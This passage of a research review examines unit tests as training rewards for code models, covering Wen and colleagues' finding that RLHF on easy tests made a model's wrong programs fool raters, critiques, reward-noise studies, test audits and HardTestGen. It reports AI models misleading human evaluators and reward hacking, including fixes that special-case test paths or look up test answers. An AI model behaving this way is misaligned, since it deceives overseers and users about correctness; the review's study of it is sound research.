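| Wrong only on edge cases | 30 | 30 | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| Plainly wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 20 | 44 | 22 |

The invented rater accepts wrong programs about as often as the students in Wen and colleagues' study did. He accepts 26 of the 80 wrong programs, or 32.5%. The students accepted 29.6% of the starting model's wrong programs, measured on problems that both models got wrong.

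Sorting the 100 programs by the rater's verdict and the test result gives two two-by-two tables, one for each set of tests.

| Simplest tests (invented numbers) | Tests accept | Tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| Timed rater accepts | 39 | 5 |
| Timed rater rejects | 11 | 45 |

| Full suite (invented numbers) | Tests accept | Tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| Timed rater accepts | 18 | 26 |
| Timed rater rejects | 2 | 54 |

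For verdicts that can only be yes or no, Pearson's correlation comes straight from such a table. If *a* is the number of programs that both accept, *d* the number that both reject, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of disagreement, then

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

For the simplest tests this is (39 × 45 − 5 × 11) / √(44 × 56 × 50 × 50), or 0.68. For the full suite it is 0.46. The simplest tests match the timed rater better, by about twice the margin in the real study.

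The same calculation for the expert uses these tables.

| Simplest tests (invented numbers) | Tests accept | Tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 22 | 0 |
| Expert rejects | 28 | 50 |

| Full suite (invented numbers) | Tests accept | Tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 19 | 3 |
| Expert rejects | 1 | 77 |

Now the simplest tests reach only 0.53 and the full suite reaches 0.88. The programs and the tests are exactly as before.

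The two sets of tests give different results only on the 30 programs that are wrong only on edge cases, so the whole reversal comes from this group. These programs pass the simplest tests and fail the full suite. The timed rater accepts 21 of them, so the simplest tests match his judgement on 21 and the full suite on nine. The expert accepts three, so the simplest tests match her judgement on three and the full suite on 27. If the timed rater's other judgements stay the same, the simplest tests correlate better with his ratings when he accepts more than about 46% of this group, and the full suite does when he accepts less.

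A developer could therefore learn a good deal from measuring how often the judge accepts programs that pass the simplest tests but fail the full suite. An overall correlation mixes that figure with many easy cases. In the example, the simplest tests' correlation comes entirely from the 50 plainly wrong programs. Without those, the simplest tests would accept every remaining program, so they could not distinguish the programs the rater approves from the ones he rejects. The full suite would still have a correlation of 0.24 with his verdicts.

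As a model improves during training, it makes fewer obvious mistakes, so simple tests that match a hurried rater's judgements well at the start may match them poorly later.

A different mix of programs can also shrink the gap without reversing it. Suppose the model learns to fix 20 of the 30 edge-case failures, so that 40 programs are correct, ten are wrong only on edge cases and 50 are plainly wrong. If the timed rater keeps the same habits, his correlation is 0.76 with the simplest tests and 0.69 with the full suite. The gap falls from 0.22 to 0.07 although he is no more careful. The gap of 0.10 that Wen and colleagues found likewise depends on both their students and their programs, and a different model could produce a different gap with the same students.

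Tests can correlate better with a human rater than two raters correlate with each other. In the original mix, two timed raters who make errors independently would have a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.68 between either rater and the simplest tests. This is because both raters' chance errors lower their correlation with each other, while the tests add no chance errors of their own.

That consistency becomes a problem when the tests are used as a reward. The timed rater catches 30% of the edge-case failures, so a model trained on his verdicts would sometimes lose its reward for such a program. The simplest tests catch none of them, so a model trained on those tests would never lose its reward for one. If the developer in this example chose tests by their correlation with the timed rater, the reward would go to 50 programs, 28 of which the expert would reject. With the full suite, the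 reward would go to 20 programs, one of which the expert would reject.

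## What models learned from simple tests and from full suites

A reward that agrees with human ratings does not necessarily train a model to write programs that people should accept. Wen and colleagues trained a model on the two simplest tests in one run and on the full suite in another. People then rated the programs from both runs. The results are from 2024, and the model had seven billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

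### After training on the two simplest tests

The researchers started with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open coding model, and trained it to imitate the reference solutions to 2,148 APPS problems. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems, using the simplest-tests reward and PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO compares each reward with a learned forecast, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's mean reward.

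The students approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than the starting model's, but correctness barely improved. The students' error rate, the share of their verdicts that contradicted the full suite, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, where random guessing would give 50%.

A little algebra shows where the extra approvals went. Let FP be the share of all programs that are wrong but approved, and FN the share that are correct but rejected. Then

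change in approval = change in correctness + ΔFP − ΔFN,

change in error rate = ΔFP + ΔFN.

If correctness did not change, ΔFP is 14.35 points and ΔFN is 0.05. In that case, almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs, and the students rejected correct programs about as often as before. Even if correctness rose by two points, ΔFP would be 13.35.

The students' false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9% on the problems that both models got wrong. If the comparison had included every problem each model got wrong, the rate could have risen even if the model's mistakes were no more convincing than before. Training might have taught the model to solve the easier problems, leaving its wrong programs on harder ones, where mistakes are harder to find.

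The restriction also makes the sample smaller, because only about 100 of the 250 problems had two wrong programs. The students accepted about 30 of the wrong programs written before training and 48 of those written after it. If each program had received one independent rating, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one study in a hundred, but the ratings were not independent because ten people supplied all of them. Wen and colleagues also compared each student's error rate on the two models' programs. Nine of the ten made more errors on the trained model's programs, and a paired t-test gave p = 0.049, just under the customary threshold of 0.05.

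Reduced effort does not explain the students' additional errors. They spent 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. But they were close to the 600-second limit, so the result may not hold for a reviewer who has an hour.

The students also seem to have had doubts, since most of the additional wrong acceptances came with 75% confidence, not 100%, although the payment scheme favoured claiming 100%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. A developer who counted only 100% ratings as approval would have seen a smaller rise in false positives.

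### How the wrong programs changed

In one problem, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 roubles. Each person has a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everyone change. The starting model's program looked up the notes of the two previous customers even when serving the first customer. Raters noticed this when they read the code and saw that the program was wrong.

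The trained model's program checks that the earlier customers exist and keeps a count of 25-rouble notes. It passed all five tests that a rater wrote for it, but it is wrong. If three customers bring notes of 25, 25 and 100 roubles, it prints YES, although the clerk owes the third customer 75 roubles and has only 50.

The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. The raters wrote these tests after training, so the model had not trained on them. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that the researchers chose the reward to imitate their raters' habits, so a program that passes the two simplest APPS tests will often pass a rater's tests too.

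The code also became harder to read. The trained model's wrong programs had higher cyclomatic complexity and fewer helper functions, which are small named functions that split a program into parts. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) defines cyclomatic complexity as the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has one path, and each `if` or loop adds another.

In another problem, the program must determine whether a list of 1s and −1s can be rearranged so that the numbers between two given positions add up to zero. The starting model put its reasoning into a short function called `check`, which compared only two numbers, so raters could see the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops with no helper function. Its rater resorted to writing tests, and the program passed them all. But the program answers "no" to every query that ends at the last position, so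 it is wrong about the full list [1, −1], which already adds up to zero.

The trained model's program for that problem fooled the rater but passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%. In a problem about winter tyres, the trained model's program also fooled its rater, but it passed more of the APPS tests than the starting model's (44.7% to 34.2%). The researchers picked these examples to illustrate how programs mislead people, so the examples cannot show how often each kind of case occurs.

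The reward did not depend on how readable the code was. Special cases are one way that complexity could grow. For a problem about fitting points onto two parallel lines, the trained model's program prints "Yes" whenever there are exactly three points, which is wrong if all three lie on a single line. Special cases like this can help a program pass easy tests, and each one adds a branch for a reader to follow.

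Few other studies could confirm this side effect. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving the quality of generated code, found that only 15 of 124 studies measured any quality they were not trying to improve.

### After training on the full suite

To test whether reinforcement learning makes programs more misleading whatever the reward, Wen and colleagues also trained a model with the full-suite reward and collected ratings on a random 160 of the 250 problems. This time correctness rose. Across the study's programming and question-answering tasks, approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the program was correct.

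The improvement in correctness needs some caution, because this run rewarded the model for passing the APPS tests, which is also how the researchers measured correctness. Any wrong programs that passed those tests would count as progress. The human ratings also favour the full suite, and they do not have this problem because the raters never saw the APPS results.

Approval barely rose even though more programs were correct. The earlier example with 100 invented programs shows how this can happen.

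### The hundred programs after training

Under the simplest-tests reward, a program that fails only on edge cases already earns 1, so correcting it doesn't raise the reward. If training turns 30 plainly wrong programs into ones that fail only on edge cases, the reward for each rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose training with the full-suite reward instead corrects 20 of the programs that are wrong only on edge cases, as in the earlier example. The timed rater and the expert accept each kind of program as often as before.

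| Invented numbers | Before training | After simplest-tests reward | After full-suite reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong only on edge cases | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Plainly wrong | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Pass the two simplest tests | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Timed rater accepts | 44 | 62 | 48 |
| Expert accepts | 22 | 25 | 39 |
| Timed rater's false positive rate | 32.5% | 55% | 20% |
| Correlation of simplest tests with timed rater | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

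The simplest-tests reward raises the number of programs the timed rater approves from 44 to 62 but leaves the number of correct programs at 20. The full-suite reward doubles the number of correct programs to 40 but raises his approvals only to 48. This gain is small because correcting a program that fails on edge cases raises its chance of approval only from 70% to 90%. A developer who judged the two rewards by this rater's approval would choose the simplest-tests reward, which produces half as many correct programs.

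The simplest tests also become a worse guide to the rater's opinion because the model trained on them. Much of their earlier agreement came from plainly wrong programs. Training removes 30 of those and replaces them with programs that the tests always accept and the rater accepts 70% of the time. The two sides now agree on accepting 60 programs and rejecting 18. The tests alone accept 20 and the rater alone accepts two, so the correlation is

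r = (60 × 18 − 20 × 2) / √(62 × 38 × 80 × 20) = 0.54.

Their correlation with the expert drops further, from 0.53 to 0.29. A developer who measured agreement only once, before training, would miss both changes.

The last column also shows why it helps to compare false positive rates on the same problems. Of the 60 programs that were wrong both before and after training, the rater accepts 12 (20%) each time, so he did not become more careful. The overall rate falls from 32.5% to 20% only because the model corrected programs that he had often accepted by mistake.

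After training with the simplest-tests reward, the rater's false positive rate rises to 55% because he sees more of the kind of program that fools him. He is no easier to fool with any given kind. The students' rate could have risen for the same reason, even if less readable code had no effect on their judgement. Or the less readable code may have made them accept programs that they would have rejected in a clearer form.

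Wen and colleagues do not separate these two effects, but someone could use their ratings to do so. The comparison would cover only wrong programs that pass both of the simplest tests, and would check whether the students accepted those written after training more often than those written before. Equal rates would suggest that the model had mainly learned to pass easy tests. If the students accepted the trained model's programs more often, its way of writing code probably misled them too.

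The right remedy depends on the problem, because harder tests would catch programs that are wrong on edge cases but would not directly make code easier to read.

### The truncated problems

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll doubt that the study used a realistic training set-up. The published settings allowed 768 tokens per problem and reserved 384 of them for the model's program, leaving 384 for the problem description. This limit truncated roughly 30% of the descriptions, which they identified by adding an end marker to each description and checking whether it was still there after truncation.

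They suggest two ways that these limits could have affected the code. The model could lose its reward if a program ran past the limit, so it had a reason to write densely, for example by leaving out helper functions to save tokens. And if the end of a problem was cut off, the model might add branches for cases that the missing text could mention. Either habit would make programs harder for the students to follow, but because of the token limits rather than the choice of tests.

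Their strongest evidence comes from the question-answering half of the study, in which a model reads a story, chooses between two answers and argues for its choice. The code cut the stories so short that, in GPT-4o's judgement, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model that supplied the reward was not given the story, so it could not check arguments against the text and could only reward those that sounded good.

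*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports a rerun of one of the two question-answering set-ups with these problems fixed. The critics gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not have people rate the answers.

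The failed replication did not repeat the programming experiment. It only measured text lengths and checked the starting model's accuracy, so it provides little direct evidence about unit tests.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in their rewards were deliberate. They wanted to simulate supervision by people who lack time or information, which for programming meant people with limited time to write tests. They still regard the misleading programs as unintended because they had not instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone. They also said that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. These are reasons to consider the limits realistic, but they do not show how much of the programming result the limits caused.

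The programming experiment is less vulnerable than the question-answering one because most of the problem descriptions fitted within the limit and the reward came from running each program on real tests. That reward therefore contained some information about correctness, while the question-answering reward was computed without the necessary facts.

The full-suite run also suggests that the choice of tests mattered. The researchers probably kept the same token limits in that run, so the model would have faced the same incomplete problems and the same pressure to write short programs. Correctness still rose, and the raters accepted far fewer wrong programs than after training on the simplest tests. The limits alone would not explain that difference.

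Truncated problems could still have made the rise in false positives larger. If the missing part of a description contains a rule for an unusual case, a model that never sees the rule can probably still pass two easy tests, and the simplest-tests reward will give it credit for a program that ignores the rule. The full-suite reward will give it no credit unless it guesses the rule. Truncated problems would therefore encourage programs that hurried raters mistake for correct, but mainly under the simplest-tests reward. The direction of the programming result probably still holds despite the critique, but a rise of 18.3 points in false positives may be too high an estimate for a model that can read the whole problem.

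### Later evidence

*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of software-repair agents, later compared weak and strong tests as training rewards. The researchers strengthened test suites that were too loose so that they rejected shortcuts that had previously passed but still accepted the reference solution. They then trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger tests, on the same 4,889 tasks. The model trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every step compared, and its score after 200 steps was higher than any the other model reached in 350. Zhang also trained models with weaker and stronger suites, on short Python exercises, and used tests to score the results.

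The *Arctic-SWE* result supports the part of the earlier finding that says stricter tests can produce more capable models. Neither comparison measured whether people became worse at judging the programs. The study by Wen and colleagues is still the main evidence on that question, and no one appears to have published a replication of its programming experiment.

Part of the study would be fairly easy to repeat. The programming model trained on the two simplest tests can be downloaded from the page *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll were able to download the starting model too. New raters could therefore judge programs from both models without any further model training, perhaps with an hour per program instead of ten minutes. Finding out what the truncation did would require a new training run for each reward, with room for whole problems and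 longer programs. The critics' question-answering runs, which had to fit entire stories, each took about three days on eight A100 processors.

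## Lenient tests: which wrong programs get rewarded and what that does

Wen and colleagues chose easy tests on purpose, but developers more often get a lenient reward by accident, because the tests supplied with a problem set miss some faults. The damage depends on which wrong programs the tests accept and whether they accept the same ones every time.

### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish between random and systematic errors in a reward. Errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the program is correct, and systematic if it also depends on other features of the problem or the program. They point out that a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so the error rates can change during training.

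Under the edge-case test in the shared-elements problem, each correct program gets an advantage of +1.73 and every other program gets −0.58. If a random glitch inverts all 16 results at once 20% of the time, every advantage changes sign in those cases. A correct program then gets 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73 = +1.04 on average, and a program with the set fault gets −0.35, so training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If the reward depends on the easy test instead, a program with the set fault gets +0.58 every time, and further training keeps reinforcing the fault.

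Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with this kind of glitch, redrawn each time a problem came up. Without noise, the model's average reward on new problems late in training was 0.890. The reward fell by less than one point when the glitch occurred up to 20% of the time, by about two points at 30%, and substantially at 40%. Zhang cites this study as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise. The study's current version sets no such threshold because the estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

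Random errors can do more harm when they affect test results individually than when they affect a whole group of programs at once. When Plesner and colleagues inverted individual test results independently, 10% of the time, the final reward was 0.852, compared with 0.883 when they inverted the results for whole groups of programs at the same rate. Individual inversions can change which programs in a group score best. But the lower figure comes from only two runs.

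*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theory of random errors based on

J = TPR − FPR,

where TPR is the share of correct programs that the tests accept and FPR is the share of wrong programs that they accept. If J is above zero, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends up. The easy test in the shared-elements problem accepts all four correct programs and eight of the 12 wrong ones, so J is 0.33, which looks safe. But training makes the crashing programs rarer. Once they are gone, every remaining wrong program passes the easy test and J is zero. All 16 programs then earn the same reward, and GRPO has nothing more to learn from the problem.

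Tolerance of bad rewards also varies with the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of rewards corrupted, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a more basic objection to studies that flip rewards at random, which is that developers mostly check answers with fixed rules, and these always give the same verdict on the same answer.

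### Plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to a program that checks sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, to see what effect the errors had. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. With an accurate checker, both went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

Like moderate random errors, systematic false negatives only delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

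Systematic false positives did lasting damage to accuracy. When the checker accepted answers that were only close, it soon accepted nearly everything the models wrote. By about step 50 the rewards gave them little to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below the level reached with an accurate checker. The same happened when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then did the sum mostly correctly. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

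The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. One variant accepted close answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It therefore accepted fewer wrong answers than the original, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

A better predictor was what Egashira and colleagues call the conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that outputs with some feature would get from a perfectly accurate reward:

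C(t) = average of A* over the outputs with feature t.

They trained a model with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative C tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive C tended to cause a plateau. In the shared-elements problem, the feature that earns the reward is passing the easy test. Four correct programs and eight with the set fault pass it, so C is (4 × 1.73 − 8 × 0.58) / 12, or +0.19. This suggests a plateau, though the rule comes from phrases planted in arithmetic answers and is only a rough guide to code.

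Switching to an accurate checker at every tenth step mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required switching at every second step.

### Three tests or a hundred

Zhang studied errors that nobody had planted. The experiment used 250 MBPP exercises and trained two versions of each model. One version was rewarded for passing an exercise's original tests, about three on average, and the other for passing about 105 extra tests instead. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Each run lasted 400 GRPO steps with groups of eight programs. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang trained two others, with 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters, the same way.

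Zhang decided in advance that a gap of less than 1.5 percentage points on new exercises would count as small. On 292 such exercises, scored with extra tests, the version of the main model trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead (90% interval, 0.42 behind to 0.74 ahead). The overall gaps for the other two models were also within the 1.5-point margin.

But the main model improved little with either reward. Its score rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 on a second benchmark. The data are consistent with a gap of 0.74 points between the two rewards, which would be about a third of the average gain.

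The rewards differed far more. During training, the version with the original tests collected 8.37 points more than the other, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought it the better model.

Much of that extra reward went to programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Not all of these disputed programs are test false positives, because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang classified all 2,821 disputed programs from the main model, using written rules with a human ruling for each exercise, and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong.

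In one exercise, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The expected answers came from a reference solution with a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0, but the correct answer is 1. Another exercise is about whole numbers, but three of its extra tests use decimals. In a third exercise, correct but slow programs run out of time on the large extra inputs.

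The 47.57% estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because a few exercises supply many of the disputed programs. The estimate began at 68.84% and fell as Zhang recognised more faults in the extra tests. The figures for the other two models are 45.37% and 62.78%, and the second was checked less thoroughly.

These faults may help explain why the stricter reward improved results so little. It withheld credit from many correct programs, so the experiment compared a lenient reward with one that was sometimes too strict. The final scores also came from the same kind of extra tests.

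### Finding the leaks before training

Zhang also tested an audit meant to predict which exercises would reward disputed programs. It requires a second, stronger set of tests but no training.

1. The untrained model writes 16 programs for each exercise.
2. A computer runs every program on the original tests and on the extra tests.
3. Among the programs that pass the original tests, the audit counts the share that fail the extra ones. This share is the exercise's leakiness. If no program passes the original tests, the exercise gets no score.
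4. The developer ranks the exercises by leakiness and looks at the worst ones first.

In the shared-elements problem, 12 of the 16 programs pass the easy test, and 8 of those 12 fail the edge-case test, so the easy test's leakiness is 8/12, or 0.67.

After training, Zhang measured what share of the rewarded programs for each exercise were disputed. The Spearman rank correlation between this share and the leakiness measured before training was 0.80, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. It was 0.79 after allowing for the difficulty of the exercises. For the other two models, the correlation was 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 exercises that the audit had flagged for the main model, 45.9% of rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of all the disputed programs came from 18 exercises, so a developer could remove much of the problem by repairing the tests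 for those exercises.

A sample of sixteen programs can miss a leak, especially on a hard exercise where few pass the original tests. If only four pass and all four also pass the extra tests, measured leakiness is zero, but the true value could be as high as 0.60. Programs written during training later revealed leaks in 74 exercises that the audit had scored as clean.

The developer also can't tell from a high score which set of tests to repair. Someone has to read a few of the disputed programs to find out. The capital-letters exercise, for example, would score high because its extra tests are wrong.

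### Existing errors or new ones

Zhang argues that a model trained with weak tests goes on making mistakes it already made, rather than learning new tricks for passing the tests.

If the models were learning tricks, the share of the reward going to disputed programs should have grown. In the main model, that share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang later trained the two smaller models for 800 steps and again found no growth. That result is convincing for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but Zhang would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points in the runs with the smallest model.

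Zhang also collected new programs from the untrained models for 11 cases in which training had kept rewarding the same kind of wrong output. In nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' disputed programs as it was after training. The wrong programs had not converged on one trick. In the case with the most wrong programs, all 55 were different. A search of the disputed programs found no sign of code written to cheat the tests.

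The way GRPO computes advantages helps explain this. Two programs in the same group that both pass get the same advantage, even if one is correct and the other is wrong. The reward therefore favors neither program over the other, so a mistake the model already makes can survive training.

The exception is a group in which every passing program is disputed, because all the encouragement then goes to disputed programs. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups that contained any passing program, so there was some pressure towards wrong code. This pressure had no visible effect on small models in 400 or 800 steps, but it might with longer training or larger models.

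The overall gap of 0.20 points could also hide harm on particular exercises. On 47 new exercises that the audit rated as leaky, the version trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher, with almost no gap on the other 81 MBPP exercises. But five exercises account for 60% of that lead, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a gap of similar size in the opposite direction.

### Why Zhang and Wen found different effects

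Zhang's small effect and the much larger one in the study of misled students come from very different experiments.

| | Wen and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient reward | The two easiest of about 34 tests | About three original tests |
| Stricter reward | All the tests | About 105 extra tests, without the originals |
| Problems | Algorithmic problems from APPS | Short MBPP exercises |
| Model size | 7 billion parameters | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters |
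| Human ratings | Yes | No |

The most striking change Wen and colleagues found was that their student raters accepted many more wrong programs after the model was trained. Zhang's experiment had no human raters, so it could not have shown whether the small models' wrong programs became more convincing.

Both studies measured correctness, but stricter tests clearly helped in one and barely helped in the other. One likely reason is that the lenient tests were not equally lenient. The two easiest tests out of 34 probably let through far more wrong programs than three tests not chosen for being easy. In Zhang's audit of the main model, about 85% of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extra ones, so the two rewards usually agreed. Model size may also matter, since Zhang's main model improved by only about two points under either reward.

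Zhang's argument about existing errors is also compatible with raters being misled. A model can mislead people more just by making a familiar kind of mistake more often, as in the example with 100 invented programs.

### How common lenient tests are

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for lenient tests in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model, received each task's description, its main tests and the beginning of the correct fix, then proposed up to three wrong fixes that might pass.

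The first version of the study reported that the tests for 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) accepted a wrong fix. Zhang quotes a range of 25% to 28.5% from that version, which also covered R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Rajan has since corrected these figures. A comparison with the real solutions showed that for three of the 14 tasks, the only "wrong" fixes that passed were correct, which leaves 11 tasks (22.4%). For R2E-Gym, Rajan now reports two to four of 16 tasks.

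The result depends heavily on which model searches for the fixes. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a fix that behaved differently from the reference fix passed the tests on an average of 57.8% of the same 49 tasks. Some of these fixes may still be correct, since a task can have several valid solutions. If only differences on cases mentioned in the task description are counted, the figures are 8.2% for the weaker model and 21.8% for the stronger one.

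These percentages show how many tasks could reward a wrong program if a model tried to write one. For training, the share of rewarded programs that are wrong matters more. Rajan examined 873 fixes from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Each had been included because it passed its task's tests. On a case mentioned in the task description, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and a second reviewer's verdicts put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. The same approach gave 5.4% for fixes from R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3% for a third data set. No person checked these verdicts.

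Some of the wrong fixes were ordinary mistakes, but others targeted the tests. One contained a special case for the exact path a test checked. Another recognised the random numbers the tests used and looked up the answers in a table. Zhang's search found nothing like this in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the finding that lenient tests only preserve ordinary mistakes may not hold for more capable models.

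### Are 60% of the programs that pass APPS wrong?

He, Choi and colleagues (2025) state in *HARDTESTGEN*, a paper on generating harder tests, that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. If so, passing those tests would be a poor definition of correctness, and it is the one Wen and colleagues used.

He et al. cite the APPS paper for this figure, but it comes from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. The AlphaCode researchers had a model with about one billion parameters write 10,000 programs for each APPS problem. From the problems with at least one passing program, they picked 50 at random and checked one passing program for each by hand. Of the 50 programs, 30 were wrong and another five were correct but too slow.

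With only 50 programs, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. More importantly, the figure describes one program per solved problem, from a weak model that had 10,000 attempts, so it is not a fixed property of APPS. When a model rarely writes a correct program, most of the programs that pass can be wrong even if the tests accept only a small share of wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones.

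| Share of the model's programs that are correct | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 35% | 2% |

The starting model in the study of misled students passed all the tests about 35% of the time, so probably far fewer than 60% of its passing programs were wrong. But the 2% in the table may still be too low for that model, because a better model's mistakes can be harder for tests to catch, and training on the tests favours any wrong program that passes them.

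Lenient APPS tests also affect some of Wen and colleagues' results more than others. Their false positive rate covers only programs that failed at least one test. Lenient tests can remove wrong programs from this group but can't add correct ones, so the 18.3-point rise doesn't depend on whether the 60% figure is right. Lenient tests have more effect on the correctness scores and the students' overall error rate, which would count a student as mistaken for rightly rejecting a wrong program that passed.

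## Hard and adversarial tests: how they are built, what they gain and where they fail

The obvious remedy for lenient tests is to add harder ones. Larger inputs alone often aren't enough, because many wrong programs fail only on inputs with a particular structure. An adversarial test is designed to make a plausible but wrong program fail.

In an example from He and colleagues, a program is given a tree in which every node except the root is joined to one parent by an edge of a given length. The program must add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. A fast program works down from the root and gets each node's distance by adding one edge to its parent's distance. A naive program walks from every node up to the root, edge by edge. Both get the right answer, but the naive program is slow when the tree is deep.

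Suppose a tree has 100,000 nodes, each attached to a randomly chosen earlier node. The average node is about 11 edges from the root, so the naive program takes about 1.1 million steps and finishes quickly. If each node is instead attached to the one just before it, the tree is a chain. The average distance is then 50,000 edges and the program takes about five billion steps, far too many for a typical contest time limit. A random generator will almost never produce a chain, so someone has to design that test deliberately.

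### How HardTestGen works

He et al. designed HardTestGen to find such inputs automatically for contest problems that already have human solutions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads the problem and one of the solutions, then produces the inputs.

1. **Small inputs.** The model writes ten short inputs in the style of the examples in the problem statement.
2. **Random inputs.** The model writes a generator, a short program that returns a random input within the problem's limits, and HardTestGen runs it 20 times. This yields large inputs, which a model can't reliably write out itself.
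3. **Inputs balanced by output type.** If the answers fall into a few categories, such as yes and no, the model writes a generator for each category in place of the random one. HardTestGen runs each generator ten times.
4. **Adversarial inputs.** The model describes several flawed programs that someone might write and works out when each would fail or run too long. It then writes a generator for each of those situations, and HardTestGen runs each one ten times.

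The third step matters for a problem that asks whether repeated multiplication by 2 and 3 can turn one number into another. The answer is no for almost every random pair, so a program that always said no would pass nearly all the random tests. The generator for "yes" cases starts with a number and keeps multiplying it by 2 or 3 to produce the second number.

In one example of the fourth step, a program must decide whether a whole number is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that answers yes for every even number is wrong only for 2, so the adversarial generator always returns 2. In another problem, a player starts on any square in a row and moves right for as long as the next square is no higher. The program must find the largest possible number of moves. A program written by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct tried every starting square in turn. With random heights, each attempt ended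 after a step or two, so the program passed the small and random tests. It ran out of time on an adversarial input with 100,000 steadily falling heights.

Some generated inputs break the problem's rules, so the model also writes a validator function to check each input, and HardTestGen discards those that fail. The instructions let the validator skip any rule that would take too long to check, so some invalid inputs may remain.

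HardTestGen gets expected outputs by running up to eight human solutions on every input. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it uses their shared answers. Two solutions with the same mistake would still produce a wrong test.

For 25.4% of the problems, the model also writes a function to compare answers, because a correct answer can take more than one form. In one problem, the answer is T divided by X, and any value within 0.001 is accepted. The tests in TACO, the older collection of contest problems, compare the text of the answers, so a correct program that printed ten decimal places failed them.

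He and colleagues tried the procedure on about 32,500 problems and obtained tests for 81.9% of them, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem. For another 6.6%, it failed because all the supposedly correct human solutions were wrong. The resulting collection, HardTests, has about 39 tests per problem.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a set of tests separates correct programs from wrong ones:

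precision = TP / (TP + FP),

recall = TP / (TP + FN).

TP is the number of correct programs that the tests accept, FP is the number of incorrect programs they accept (false positives), and FN is the number of correct programs they reject (false negatives). Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept.

He and colleagues had three models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems. They also collected human contestants' programs for 800 problems. The contest sites' official tests or verdicts determined which programs were correct. Each cell below gives precision, then recall, in per cent.

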